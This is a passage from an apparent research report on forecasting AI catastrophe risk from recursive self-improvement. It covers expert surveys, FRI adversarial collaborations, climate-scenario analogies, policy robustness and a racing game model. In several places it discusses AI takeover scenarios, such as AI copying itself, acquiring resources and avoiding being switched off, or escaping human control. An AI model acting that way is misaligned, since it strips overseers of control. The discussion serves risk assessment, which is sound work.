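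The arithmetic mean seems the better choice for AI catastrophe. Much of the disagreement is about which picture of AI is correct, which is close to the case where one expert has the right model. The Metaculus results come from questions that people could later check, but nobody can check whether a one-in-a-million estimate of AI catastrophe reflects knowledge or carelessness.

With either method, the result depends on which figures one averages. Maria and Tom both say 10.2%, so their average should be 10.2%. But an analyst who averages their component figures separately gets a 25% chance of a crossing and a 58.5% risk given a crossing, which combine to a headline estimate of 15.4% that neither of them believes. Her mistake is to weight their conditional risks equally. Maria thought a crossing four times as likely as Tom did, so if one happens, she will have predicted it better, and her conditional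 risk should get four times the weight of his. The average risk given a crossing is then 37.8%, which brings the headline estimate back to 10.2%.

### Common mistakes

The simplest mistake is to count the regime weight twice. Hubinger's ">10%" is a headline estimate, so it already includes the chance of RSI. Someone who misreads it as the risk after RSI and multiplies it by a 40% chance of RSI will report 4%.

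Forecasters can also count the same catastrophe twice. Maria's crossings add 9.6 points to her estimate. Suppose she also puts the chance of an AI takeover at 8% and expects three-quarters of those takeovers to follow a crossing. Adding the two figures gives 17.6%, but 6 of the 8 takeover points are already included in the 9.6, so the correct total is 11.6%.

A less obvious mistake is to multiply an average weight by an average risk when the two are connected. Suppose Maria is unsure how easy it is for AI to improve itself, and her 40% is the average of two equally likely possibilities, a 70% chance of a crossing and a 10% chance. Her 24% is also an average, of a 40% risk and an 8% risk. Her headline estimate then depends on which figures go together:

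| Where a crossing is more likely, it is | Risk given a crossing | Headline estimate |
|---|---|---|
| More dangerous (70% goes with 40%) | 36% | 15.0% |
| Equally dangerous | 24% | 10.2% |
| Less dangerous (70% goes with 8%) | 12% | 5.4% |

The first row fits a world where easy self-improvement means fast self-improvement, which leaves people little time to find faults. The last row fits a world where companies go ahead mainly when they have good evidence that doing so is safe. Maria's two averages aren't enough to choose between the rows, so she has to imagine the futures in which a crossing happens and estimate the risk in those.

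Finally, forecasters can leave out some possible futures. Suppose Maria based her 1% for p0 on quiet decades, but these are just half of the decades without a crossing. In the other half, AI does nearly all the research, and the risk is 8%. Her p0 should then be 4.5%, which raises her headline estimate from 10.2% to 12.3%.

Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* presents a tool from a 2026 project that arranges the ways AI could cause a catastrophe as a tree, lets people enter their own probabilities, and shows how much the total depends on each assumption. A forecaster can use the tree to check which branches her estimate has missed. She should also keep some probability for dangers that are not on the tree, because any future she leaves out counts as perfectly safe in her total.

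## Asking experts for conditional estimates

We can see where Maria and Tom disagree because both gave the three figures behind their 10.2%. Real experts usually give only an overall estimate. To find out whether they differ on the chance of a crossing or on the risk after it, a researcher has to ask about each.

### Asking for the parts and the whole

A good interview has five steps:

1. Define the condition so that someone could later judge it true or false.
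2. Ask for the probability that it comes true by a deadline.
3. Ask for the risk of catastrophe by the same deadline if it does, and if it does not.
4. Ask for the headline estimate as a separate question.
5. Calculate the headline estimate from the parts, show the expert any difference, and let her decide what to change.

Defining the condition is the hardest step, because the conditions that are easiest to check are often the wrong ones. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), a forecasting researcher says that the more concrete a threshold for regulation is, the less it has to do with the intelligence explosion that people fear. For example, an auditor can check whether AI writes 95% of a company's code, but that could happen while people still choose every experiment. A reasonable compromise is to describe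 the condition in words and name the people who will judge whether it has been met.

The last two steps catch mistakes. Suppose an expert puts the chance of a crossing at 20%, and the risk at 30% if one happens and 1% if it doesn't. These figures imply a headline estimate of 6.8%, but she says 12%. Perhaps she had extinction in mind for the conditional questions and any loss of control for the headline. The interviewer can't know which answer is wrong, so he should leave the correction to her.

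### Two ways to hear "if RSI happens"

An expert can treat "if RSI happens" as news about what the world is like, or as a change that someone makes to the world. Suppose she thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that companies will usually hold back if their safety tests go badly:

| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crossing | 60% | 20% |
| Risk after a crossing | 5% | 45% |

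If she hears that a crossing has happened, she should conclude that alignment is probably easy, because three-quarters of crossings happen when it is. Her conditional estimate of the risk is 15%. But if someone steals a model and starts RSI regardless of the tests, she learns nothing about alignment from the crossing, and her estimate is 25%.

The 15% is the correct figure for the basic formula. If the chance of a crossing is 40%, crossings add 6 percentage points to her headline estimate. Using the 25% would wrongly add 10. A government that wants to know how dangerous a forced or reckless start would be needs the 25%.

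Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, ran into this ambiguity when they asked 22 people how a year of economic growth above 15% would change their estimates of AI risk. Ten would raise their estimates, eight would lower them and four would leave them unchanged. One participant would lower his to about 25%, because such a year would show that humanity had survived very powerful AI for at least that long. He was not claiming that growth makes AI safer. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants treated the conditions as evidence in this way, so their answers are little help in identifying which events would themselves cause harm.

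### Sceptics and concerned experts

The 22 people were taking part in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Hadshar describes an earlier tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held in 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-term questions. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other, and some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly heard the arguments for worrying about AI.

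In April and May 2023, FRI brought together eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. They read background material, argued on a forum and held video calls in pairs, in which each had to summarise the other's view.

The sceptics and the concerned group estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously,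 so this small convergence was partly due to events outside the project.

FRI chose these people because they disagreed, so the 20-point gap does not show how divided experts are in general. But misunderstanding can't explain much of the gap, because each side could state the other's main arguments well.

The participants also looked for questions that time would settle by 2030 and that would bring them closer together. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and FRI collected forecasts on the most promising. The best question was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. For the pair of opponents with the median result, the answer would change their estimates as follows:

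| | Sceptic | Concerned participant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find such AI | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they do not | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The gap between the pair's estimates would grow if evaluators found such AI. It shrinks on average only because both participants thought this less likely than not, and the concerned participant would lower their estimate slightly if evaluators didn't find it. Assuming a 22% chance of a positive finding, which is a compromise between the pair's forecasts, the expected gap is about one point smaller than before. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, put the reduction at 1.2 points, or 5%.

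The sceptics could not expect their estimates to change much. By conservation of expected evidence, someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to later raising that estimate to 1%. The groups also trusted different people. If several leading alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change.

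The groups' estimates were much closer when FRI asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or average well-being below 4 on a scale of 10.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

The wider definition does part of the work. Before 2100, the concerned group's figure is less than five times the sceptics', compared with about 170 times for existential catastrophe, although the gap in percentage points is larger. The longer period then brings the totals within ten points of each other. (The sceptics' three periods add up to 39.6%, not 30%, because each figure is the median of a separate set of answers. An analyst who needs a group's total should add up each person's answers before taking the median.)

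### Did they differ on weights or on conditional risk?

Two of FRI's questions come close to RSI. One was whether, by 2030, an AI would write software that is better at writing AI software, and put it to use, without asking anyone. The other was whether the computing power needed for the best performance in some major field of AI would fall a hundredfold within a month, which both groups tended to see as a sign of self-improvement. The medians were:

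| | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| **AI writes better AI unasked** | 10% | 2% |
| Risk by 2100 if so | 30% | 0.21% |
| Risk by 2100 if not | 21% | 0.10% |
| **Hundredfold gain in a month** | 15% | 2% |
| Risk by 2100 if so | 32% | 0.30% |
| Risk by 2100 if not | 23% | 0.10% |

The groups differed by a factor of five on the chance that AI would write better AI unasked, but by a factor of more than 140 on the risk if it did. Suppose each group's medians were one person's answers. A sceptic who adopted the concerned group's 10% chance but kept her own conditional risks would have a headline estimate of only 0.11%. If she instead kept her own 2% chance and adopted their conditional risks, her estimate would be about 21%.

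This suggests that the groups disagreed mostly about conditional risk. They also agreed that AI would probably exceed people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with the sceptics giving this a 90% probability and the concerned group 88%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. The sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, robots would develop slowly, and society might decide not to use powerful AI widely. If the boundary were set at the point where AI becomes the main force, the groups would give very different probabilities of crossing it this century.

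The comparison has other weaknesses. The events had to happen by 2030 but the catastrophe could happen as late as 2100, so the concerned group's 21% "if not" estimate probably includes many cases where RSI happens after 2030. The two groups may also have pictured different events. If an AI is said to have improved its own software, a sceptic may imagine a program that fits the wording but does nothing alarming, while a worried researcher imagines an AI beyond anyone's control.

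Participants also spent only about ten minutes on each of these questions, and more thought can change the answer a lot. FRI asked about two incidents by 2030 in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. After ten minutes, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe, given such incidents, at 37%. When FRI asked again and suggested spending about an hour on it, the median was 17%, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

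FRI calculated the risk if an event did not happen from each person's other answers, rather than asking for it directly. This exposes some contradictions. For example, if someone gives a headline estimate of 2%, a 20% chance of the event and a 15% risk if it happens, the event contributes 3 percentage points (20% × 15%) to the total, so the risk without it would have to be negative. FRI dropped 13 forecasts, about 2% of the total, for contradictions of this kind. Smaller contradictions went undetected, because a figure calculated from the other three is always consistent with them.

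### Conditional trees

FRI has also asked experts to choose the conditions themselves. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 forecasting questions. A conditional tree starts with an event that would change an expert's estimate a lot. The expert then picks further events for the world in which it happens and for the world in which it does not. A small tree with invented numbers could look like this:

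| By 2028, AI does nearly all the research at a leading company | By 2030, progress keeps accelerating without more people or chips | Chance of this branch | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 20% | 30% |
| Yes | No | 20% | 8% |
| No | Not needed | 60% | 2% |

The headline estimate is 8.8%. It would rise to 19% if AI took over the research by 2028 and fall to 2% if it did not, so learning which happened would move the estimate by about 8 points on average. Suppose a new AI law is as likely as not, and the estimate would be 8% with the law and 9.6% without it. Learning whether the law passed would then move the estimate by only 0.8 points. The expert should therefore give priority to tracking whether AI is taking over the research.

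FRI calls this the value of information and measures it on a logarithmic scale so that changes in very small risks also count. An alarming event can have little information value if it is very unlikely. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration would have raised their estimates tenfold if evaluators found AI that could copy itself and avoid being switched off, but they gave this only a 1% chance.

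Trees suit RSI well because they separate the automation of research from the acceleration that might follow. But at each new level, the expert has to imagine a less familiar world. An expert who finds it hard to estimate the risk after automation will find it even harder after two or three further events.

### Current surveys and panels

Few surveys use such conditions, and their definitions of catastrophe vary widely. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth round of questions that the Forecasting Research Institute put to its standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The panelists estimated the chance that a catastrophe from any source would kill more than 10% of the world's population, and the chance that one directly caused by AI would do so.

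The Automatic AI Risks Outlook uses the same threshold, but AI systems make its forecasts. According to Tim Harford, writing in the Financial Times in September 2026, the forecast chance that AI kills about a billion people is under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. The forecast chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 is 8.5%. The systems also forecast smaller disasters, such as the loss of a thousand lives, and people can check those forecasts sooner.

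The Outlook's figures contradict Hubinger's. If AI kills everyone by 2036, it will also have killed more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, so his ">10%" commits him to more than 10% on the Outlook's question. The different definitions and deadlines therefore make the disagreement larger. But we can't tell from the published totals whether the AI forecasters doubt that RSI will happen or doubt that it would be deadly. If they thought RSI had a 50% chance of happening by 2050, their estimate of the risk of mass death after it would have to be under 10%.

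In a Delphi study, experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers in between. *New paper* summarises one in which 272 experts gave estimates on the condition that the world carries on with business as usual. They judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But the study counted a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation as a catastrophe, so Hurricane Katrina, which did more than $100 billion of damage, would qualify. The condition is also unclear, since an expert might think that business as usual leads straight to recursive self-improvement.

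None of these definitions matches existential catastrophe as most writers on AI risk use the term:

| Definition | Counts a permanent loss of control without deaths | Counts a disaster that kills a fifth of humanity, followed by recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe, as usually defined | Yes | No |
| Adversarial collaboration | No | No |
| FRI panel and the Outlook | No | Yes |
| Delphi study | Perhaps, as intangible harm | Yes |

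The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the third survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. They also forecast when AI will reach various abilities, assuming that science continues undisrupted. Turning such a forecast into a regime weight therefore also requires accounting for war, regulation and anything else that might stop the research.

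AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024, and its methods *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. Respondents answered before the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic, so their answers are a poor guide to what researchers now think about RSI.

### Interviews about automated AI research

Field and colleagues asked more directly about RSI. In August and September 2025, they interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere for 40 to 60 minutes each. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, researchers said this automation would make other dangers worse, and in 17 they feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

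The figure of 20 out of 25 isn't evidence for a particular p1, because Field and colleagues asked how worried the researchers were about automation compared with other AI risks, not how likely a catastrophe was. They also defined automation broadly, to include any AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing the most advanced models. Someone worried about automation in this sense might be thinking of full RSI or of AI that only helps people work faster.

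The interviews are more informative about why regime weights differ. Only two researchers clearly rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, such as the concern that computing power might run short. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could come up with ideas that change a field, partly because even people can't recognise such ideas in advance.

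Both groups have reasons to be biased. Company researchers have watched AI overcome one supposed limit after another, but people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies gain from impressing investors. Academics have seen many promises about AI fail, but some said colleagues would ridicule them for taking an intelligence explosion seriously. Surveying only one group would probably give a misleading weight.

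The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who agreed came through personal contacts and recommendations. A single author identified the themes in the interviews, and Claude sorted the answers for the charts. The counts are therefore better evidence of which views exist among prominent researchers than of how common those views are.

### Questions for a survey on RSI

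No large survey appears to have asked for the risk of catastrophe conditional on self-sustaining RSI. FRI's question about AI that writes better AI comes closest, but only a couple of dozen people answered it, in 2023.

A new survey should start with a condition, such as that at least one company will have met two criteria by 31 December 2036. First, AI has done at least 95% of the work of developing a new model there, including choosing the experiments. Second, each of the company's last two equal gains in AI capability took less time than the one before, even after allowing for added people and chips. A named panel would judge whether the condition had been met. The panel would need access to company records because companies may keep such AI to themselves. Half of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected this. Experts should answer as if the panel will survive,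 since a catastrophe might leave nobody to judge whether the condition was met.

The survey should define existential catastrophe, including permanent loss of control, and then ask:

1. What is the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 31 December 2036?
2. What is the probability that the condition comes true by then?
3. Suppose you learn that it comes true, and nothing else. What is the probability of an existential catastrophe by that date?
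4. Suppose you learn that it does not come true, and nothing else. What is the probability now?
5. Suppose someone starts self-sustaining RSI at a leading company on 1 January 2028, whatever the state of safety research. What is the probability of an existential catastrophe by the end of 2036?
6. How much of your answer to question 3 is the probability of human extinction?
7. What did you imagine going wrong when you answered question 3?

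The first four questions give the terms of the formula and a check on them. The fifth treats RSI as a change someone makes to the world. Half the experts should answer the first question last, to show whether thinking about RSI changes the headline estimate. The survey should also repeat the first four questions with a deadline of 2100, because people who seem to disagree about the danger may mainly disagree about when it will come.

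The last question matters because an estimate can be accurate and still omit what people need to know. Harford retells how planners at a mainframe computer maker carefully forecast the demand for computing power but failed to ask whether customers would want it in mainframes or laptops. Similarly, two experts who both say 30% might be picturing different disasters, as the members of Conitzer's working group were.

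## What to do when the probabilities themselves cannot be trusted

Even a well-designed survey would only collect opinions about the chance of a crossing, and nobody has a record of predicting such events. Some people would state a regime weight anyway, because every decision about AI depends on how likely people think recursive self-improvement is. Others would refuse, because a government may mistake a guess for a measurement. About 25 years ago, climate scientists had the same argument.

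### The dispute over climate scenarios

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century. One group describes a rich and fairly equal world with clean technology, and another describes a rich world that runs on fossil fuels. The scenario report argued that nobody could assign a likelihood to any scenario, according to *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004). The IPCC then used the scenarios to project 1.4 to 5.8°C of warming over the century. The previous maximum had been 3.5°C. The IPCC (2007) later wrote that the new maximum was controversial and that some assumptions behind high emissions, such as rapid growth in both income and population, seemed less likely than others.

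The climatologist Stephen Schneider wanted the IPCC to give probabilities. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (*Nature*, 2001), he argued that we must assess how likely global warming is before we can combat it. Two months later, also in *Nature*, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) argued in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should instead study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess the most likely one. Nakicenovic was the lead author of the IPCC's scenario report.

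Schneider's best argument, made in *Climate Change* (2006), is that we need probabilities to set priorities. A ten-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth would be an unimaginable catastrophe, but we aren't all working to stop one because the odds are about one in 100 million a year. He put the chance of "nasty events" from climate change at one in two or more. He also warned that if scientists withhold the odds, politicians will guess what the scientists think. Some IPCC authors had called the panel's scenarios "equally sound", which Schneider found ridiculous. When he asked his audiences whether the equal, clean world was more probable than the one that runs on fossil fuels, no more than half a dozen people out of thousands thought so.

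His opponents answered that no method of assigning probabilities to a 100-year forecast was accepted widely enough to pass the IPCC's review. Lempert and colleagues added that experts routinely underestimate uncertainty, and that politicians tend to believe whichever probabilities suit their values. If so, publishing probabilities would not stop politicians from choosing the ones they like.

Other researchers calculated the probabilities anyway. One team put the 90% range for warming at 1.1–4.5°C, and another, using different methods, put it at 1.7–4.9°C. The ranges differ, but both end well below 5.8°C, and policymakers could have used that information.

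The IPCC (2023) stated in its slides that "the likelihood of an individual scenario cannot be defined", and it has not changed that position, though it considers the full range valuable for cautious planning. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) explains that in 2026, scientists preparing the next set of scenarios judged the emissions in the highest existing one implausible, partly because of trends in the cost of renewable energy. That scenario was never meant as a forecast, as Eos' *Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario* points out, but President Trump called the scientists' judgment an admission that the UN's projections had been wrong.

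This episode supports Schneider, because people treat a scenario without a probability as a prediction. It also supports his opponents, because anyone assigning a probability in 2001 would have had to guess the price of solar panels decades later.

One objection to scenario probabilities does not apply to AI regimes. The objection is that any single scenario has a probability of almost zero, because there are infinitely many possible futures. The climate researchers Dessai and Hulme replied that a scenario can stand for a cluster of similar futures, and that people can judge one cluster likelier than another. A regime is already such a cluster. But AI risk is harder to estimate than climate change in another respect. Scientists can use past temperatures to estimate how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, regardless of how much people decide to emit, but they have no such record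 for the risk after a crossing.

### What a decision reveals about the weight

Those who want to state a weight often say that every decision implies one. To see how far this is true, imagine a government that can choose between three policies (the numbers are invented). It can carry on as now. It can pay for a modest programme, with better security and inspectors in the AI companies. Or it can pay for a crash programme of safety research on a wartime scale. A cost of one point means that the government would pay that much to lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point:

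| Policy | Cost | Risk without a crossing | Risk given a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | None | 1% | 24% |
| Modest programme | 1 point | 1% | 16% |
| Crash programme | 5 points | 1% | 8% |

Suppose the policies don't affect the chance of a crossing. Adding the cost to the headline risk then gives a total for each policy, and the lowest total is best:

| Policy | Weight 10% | Weight 30% | Weight 60% |
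|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | **3.3** | 7.9 | 14.8 |
| Modest programme | 3.5 | **6.5** | 11.0 |
| Crash programme | 6.7 | 8.1 | **10.2** |

Carrying on is best if the weight is below 12.5%, the modest programme is best between 12.5% and 50%, and the crash programme is best above 50%. A government that chooses the modest programme is therefore acting as if the weight were in the middle range. Its choice doesn't imply a single number, so two ministers who put the weight at 15% and 45% can vote for the same bill.

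Lempert and colleagues recommend using probabilities to show which beliefs would justify a policy. An analyst can show that anyone who thinks a certain danger is more likely than not should prefer one policy to another, and leave people to decide whether they think so. They contrast this with presenting a probability as a fact about the world, which tempts people to treat an abstract number as a measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about AI risk estimates is mostly about presenting probabilities as facts.

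### Intervals of probability

A forecaster who doesn't trust any single weight can give a range. If she will claim only that the weight lies between 0.1 and 0.6, the risk under the first policy is between 3.3% and 14.8%. If she is also unsure about the risk after a crossing, and puts it between 5% and 50%, the range widens to between 1.4% and 30.4%.

Giving a range is more honest than giving a number in the middle of it, but the range may not show which policy to choose. Each of the three policies is best at some weight between 0.1 and 0.6. The IPCC describes two ways to proceed. Some theorists accept that the policies can't be ranked and that reason alone favours none of them. Others turn each range back into one number. For example, a very cautious government could look only at the worst total in each row and choose the crash programme. A government that gave equal importance to the best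 and worst totals would get 9.1 for carrying on, 7.3 for the modest programme and 8.5 for the crash programme, and choose the modest one.

In this example, the cautious rule gives the same answer as a stated weight of 0.6, so a forecaster who widens her range to be modest about her knowledge also pushes the government towards the most expensive policy. The ends of a range need as much justification as a single estimate, but that justification is harder to ask for because "between 0.1 and 0.6" sounds like an admission of ignorance.

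A range of probabilities is most useful when the same option is best across all of it. If evidence narrowed this range to 0.2–0.4, the modest programme would be best throughout, and further argument about the weight would be a waste of time. Something similar has happened in climate policy, where, according to the IPCC, studies that used imprecise probabilities reached conclusions consistent with those of earlier studies that used ordinary ones.

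### Policies that do acceptably in every regime

Robust decision making, which Lempert and others developed for problems like climate change, starts from the policies instead of the probabilities. Analysts proceed roughly as follows:

1. They list the policies that a government could adopt.
2. They use a computer to generate a large number of futures, each based on a different guess about how the world works, and test every policy in them.
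3. They look for the futures in which a promising policy does badly.
4. They look for cheap additions that would protect against those futures.
5. They report which dangers remain, and how likely someone would have to think them to prefer another policy.

The analysis uses only a few probabilities, and only at the end. The aim is to find a policy that performs well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

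Four futures are enough to show the idea. Suppose the modest programme removes a third of the risk after a crossing and the crash programme removes two-thirds, as in the example above. The totals are then:

| Chance of a crossing | Risk after it, with no programme | Carry on | Modest | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 6.1 |
| 10% | 50% | 5.9 | 5.2 | 7.6 |
| 60% | 5% | 3.4 | 3.4 | 6.4 |
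| 60% | 50% | 30.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 |
| **Furthest from the best policy** | | **15.0** | **6.0** | **4.7** |

The modest programme is best, or within a point of the best, in three of the four futures. But it is six points worse than the crash programme in the last one, so a government that wanted to minimise its largest possible mistake would choose the crash programme. If the analysts had left out the last future, the crash programme would have come last in each of the other three, and the same government would have narrowly preferred carrying on as now to the modest programme. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on such choices, and they advise critics to ask which plausible models, numbers and policies the analysts have neglected.

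In this example, the modest programme is the best choice whenever crossings would add between 3 and 12 percentage points to the headline estimate without a programme. Crossings add 9.6 points to Maria's estimate and 9.3 to Tom's, so both should support the modest programme, although they disagree about almost everything else. This holds only if both think the programme would remove a third of the risk. Tom believes that RSI is nearly always fatal, and he may doubt that a few inspectors would help. If he thinks they would remove only a tenth of the risk, the modest programme is not worth its cost to him. His policy disagreement with Maria would then be about what safety work achieves, and a better estimate of the weight would not resolve it.

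Robust decision making helps little when every protection against one future leaves people exposed to another. Lempert and colleagues say that the ordinary method of estimating the probabilities first is probably more useful when there are few ways to hedge.

### Measures that make another danger worse

Boaz Barak thinks AI policy often involves such conflicts. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he imagines that AI has turned out very badly and considers possible causes: terrorists or criminals using AI, AI escaping human control, a few people seizing power, authoritarian countries gaining the upper hand, and a "hot mess" in which many smaller problems combine.

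Some of these dangers call for more control over AI, such as keeping the strongest models for governments and trusted companies, while others call for wider distribution so that no small group has an overwhelming advantage. Suppose that restricting a model cuts the risk of catastrophic misuse from 2% to 1% but raises the risk of a power grab from 1% to 3%. The restriction has increased the total risk from 3% to 4%, but an assessment of misuse alone would show only the improvement.

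The best balance may also differ between dangers. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in computer security, because it makes bugs cheaper to fix and gives even a small hospital a round-the-clock security team. He therefore puts at least as much weight on getting AI to defenders as on keeping it from attackers. He is less sure who would benefit in the case of biological weapons. He sees a model's refusal to help as a way to gain time, which he would use for early detection of viruses, faster vaccines and checks on DNA orders.

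These measures against pandemics would be worth having in any regime, since natural diseases will keep coming. Barak also recommends alignment research, up-to-date laws on surveillance and giving strong AI to the bodies that oversee governments. His list is plausible, though he works for a company that sells access to AI and says he worries that fear will end public releases of the best models.

Barak guesses that if things do go badly, the cause will be a hot mess, with several problems combining. Testing policies against one scenario at a time could miss this. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, a terrorist attack then leads the US government to restrict new models, and a secret race with China ends in a first strike. The restriction looks sensible as a response to the terrorist attack, but it is also one of the steps towards the war. To notice this, analysts would have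 to include such combinations among the futures they consider.

### Acting when a threshold is passed

A government that can't decide between the modest programme and the crash programme could start with the modest one and commit to switching if a measurement passes a threshold. Lempert and colleagues discuss climate strategies of this kind, each of which combines a rate at which to cut emissions now with a set of indicators that would signal when to change it.

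If such a trigger works perfectly, the government pays for the crash programme only in futures with a crossing, and always in time for it to have its full effect. But it could also come too late to help, or go off when no crossing is coming. The following totals use the original figures, with a 24% risk after a crossing if there is no programme. The unreliable trigger is too late for half of all crossings and gives a false alarm in a quarter of the decades without one:

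| Policy | Weight 10% | Weight 30% | Weight 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest programme only | 3.5 | 6.5 | 11.0 |
| Modest programme, perfect trigger | 3.1 | 5.3 | 8.6 |
| Modest programme, unreliable trigger | 4.2 | 6.6 | 10.2 |

At each of these weights, the perfect trigger beats all three original policies, so the government would no longer need to argue about which weight is right. The unreliable trigger is worse than no trigger when the weight is below a third. With a trigger, the government has less need for a trustworthy probability, but it needs a trustworthy measurement.

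For RSI, the greatest difficulty is that people may notice the threshold late. Even Anthropic, which has the best access to its own data, revised its position on its acceleration threshold several times within months. Faster progress also leaves less time to respond. Suppose a government sets its threshold two years before the boundary, based on the pace of progress in 2025. If AI is improving four times as fast when it reaches the threshold, the two years shrink to six months. If test results then take three months to reach the government and parliament takes two more to approve the money, one month is left for the response itself.

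There are partial remedies. Parliament can approve the money in advance, and officials can set the threshold earlier and accept more false alarms. Officials can also act on forecasts as well as measurements, though this will lead to arguments about whose forecast to believe. Another option is to reverse the burden of proof, so that the crash programme starts unless companies show they are still below the threshold. Companies would then have a reason to measure quickly.

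Thresholds also change what people do. Barak warns that if countries agree to pause at a certain point, each may race to do research as close to that point as possible. They might also disguise forbidden work, for instance by making the training of a new model look like ordinary use of an old one. A threshold on something easy to measure would make evasion even easier, because companies could stay below it while the danger grew in ways it didn't measure.

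Without any threshold, however, there may be no moment when anyone decides whether to start recursive self-improvement (RSI). Conitzer describes starting RSI as pressing a button, but adds that in reality the choice may not be so sharp unless people define a red line.

### When the other side may start RSI too

So far, only one government has been choosing. In practice a company or country also has to consider what its rivals will do, and Conitzer models this as a game between two players. Each player can start RSI or hold off. Starting brings a benefit of 1 to the player who does it and nothing to the other. Each RSI process also does expected damage *r* to both players. If both start and the risks add up, the damage is 2*r*. Your result is then:

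| | The other player starts | The other player holds off |
|---|---|---|
| **You start** | 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r* |
| **You hold off** | −*r* | 0 |

The quantity *r* measures the expected damage relative to the benefit, so it is not a probability. If RSI has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and you judge that the harm would be 7.5 times the benefit of RSI, then *r* is 0.75. Someone who agrees about the 10% but thinks the harm would be 20 times the benefit has an *r* of 2.

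Whatever the other player does, starting changes your own result by 1 − *r*. You should therefore start if *r* is below 1 and hold off if it is above 1. But both players are better off starting than holding off together only if *r* is below 1/2. This leads to three different games, and Conitzer works through an example of each:

| *r* | What both players do | Result for each | If both did the opposite |
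|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 (below 1/2) | Start | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3/4 (between 1/2 and 1) | Start | −1/2 | 0 |
| 3/2 (above 1) | Hold off | 0 | −2 |

The middle row is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. People often describe the race to RSI this way, though Conitzer reports that some participants at the FAR.AI event rejected the description. The description is correct only for a fairly narrow range of *r*. Below that range the race is harmless, and above it nobody has a reason to race.

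The risks from separate RSI processes might not add together. Perhaps any RSI process would destroy humanity, or none would, and we don't know which. A second process then adds no danger, and the damage is *r* whether one player starts or both do. If *r* is below 1, both players start and both gain, so there is no dilemma. If *r* is above 1, there are two equilibria, both players starting or both holding off, where neither can do better by changing only its own choice. With *r* at 3/2, both get 0 if they hold off and −1/2 if they start. A player who holds off while the other starts gets −3/2, the worst result.

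Conitzer compares this with two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, a candle lit by either of them will burn the whole house down. Neither would light one if the other did not, but if one already does, the other may as well too. They would probably not choose to live this way, but they could slide into it if they had always lit tiny candles and one day the shops sold only big ones. Conitzer suspects that AI companies are in a similar position, because everyone is used to everyone else pushing ahead. He thinks the truth probably lies between the two extremes, with the risks adding up only in part.

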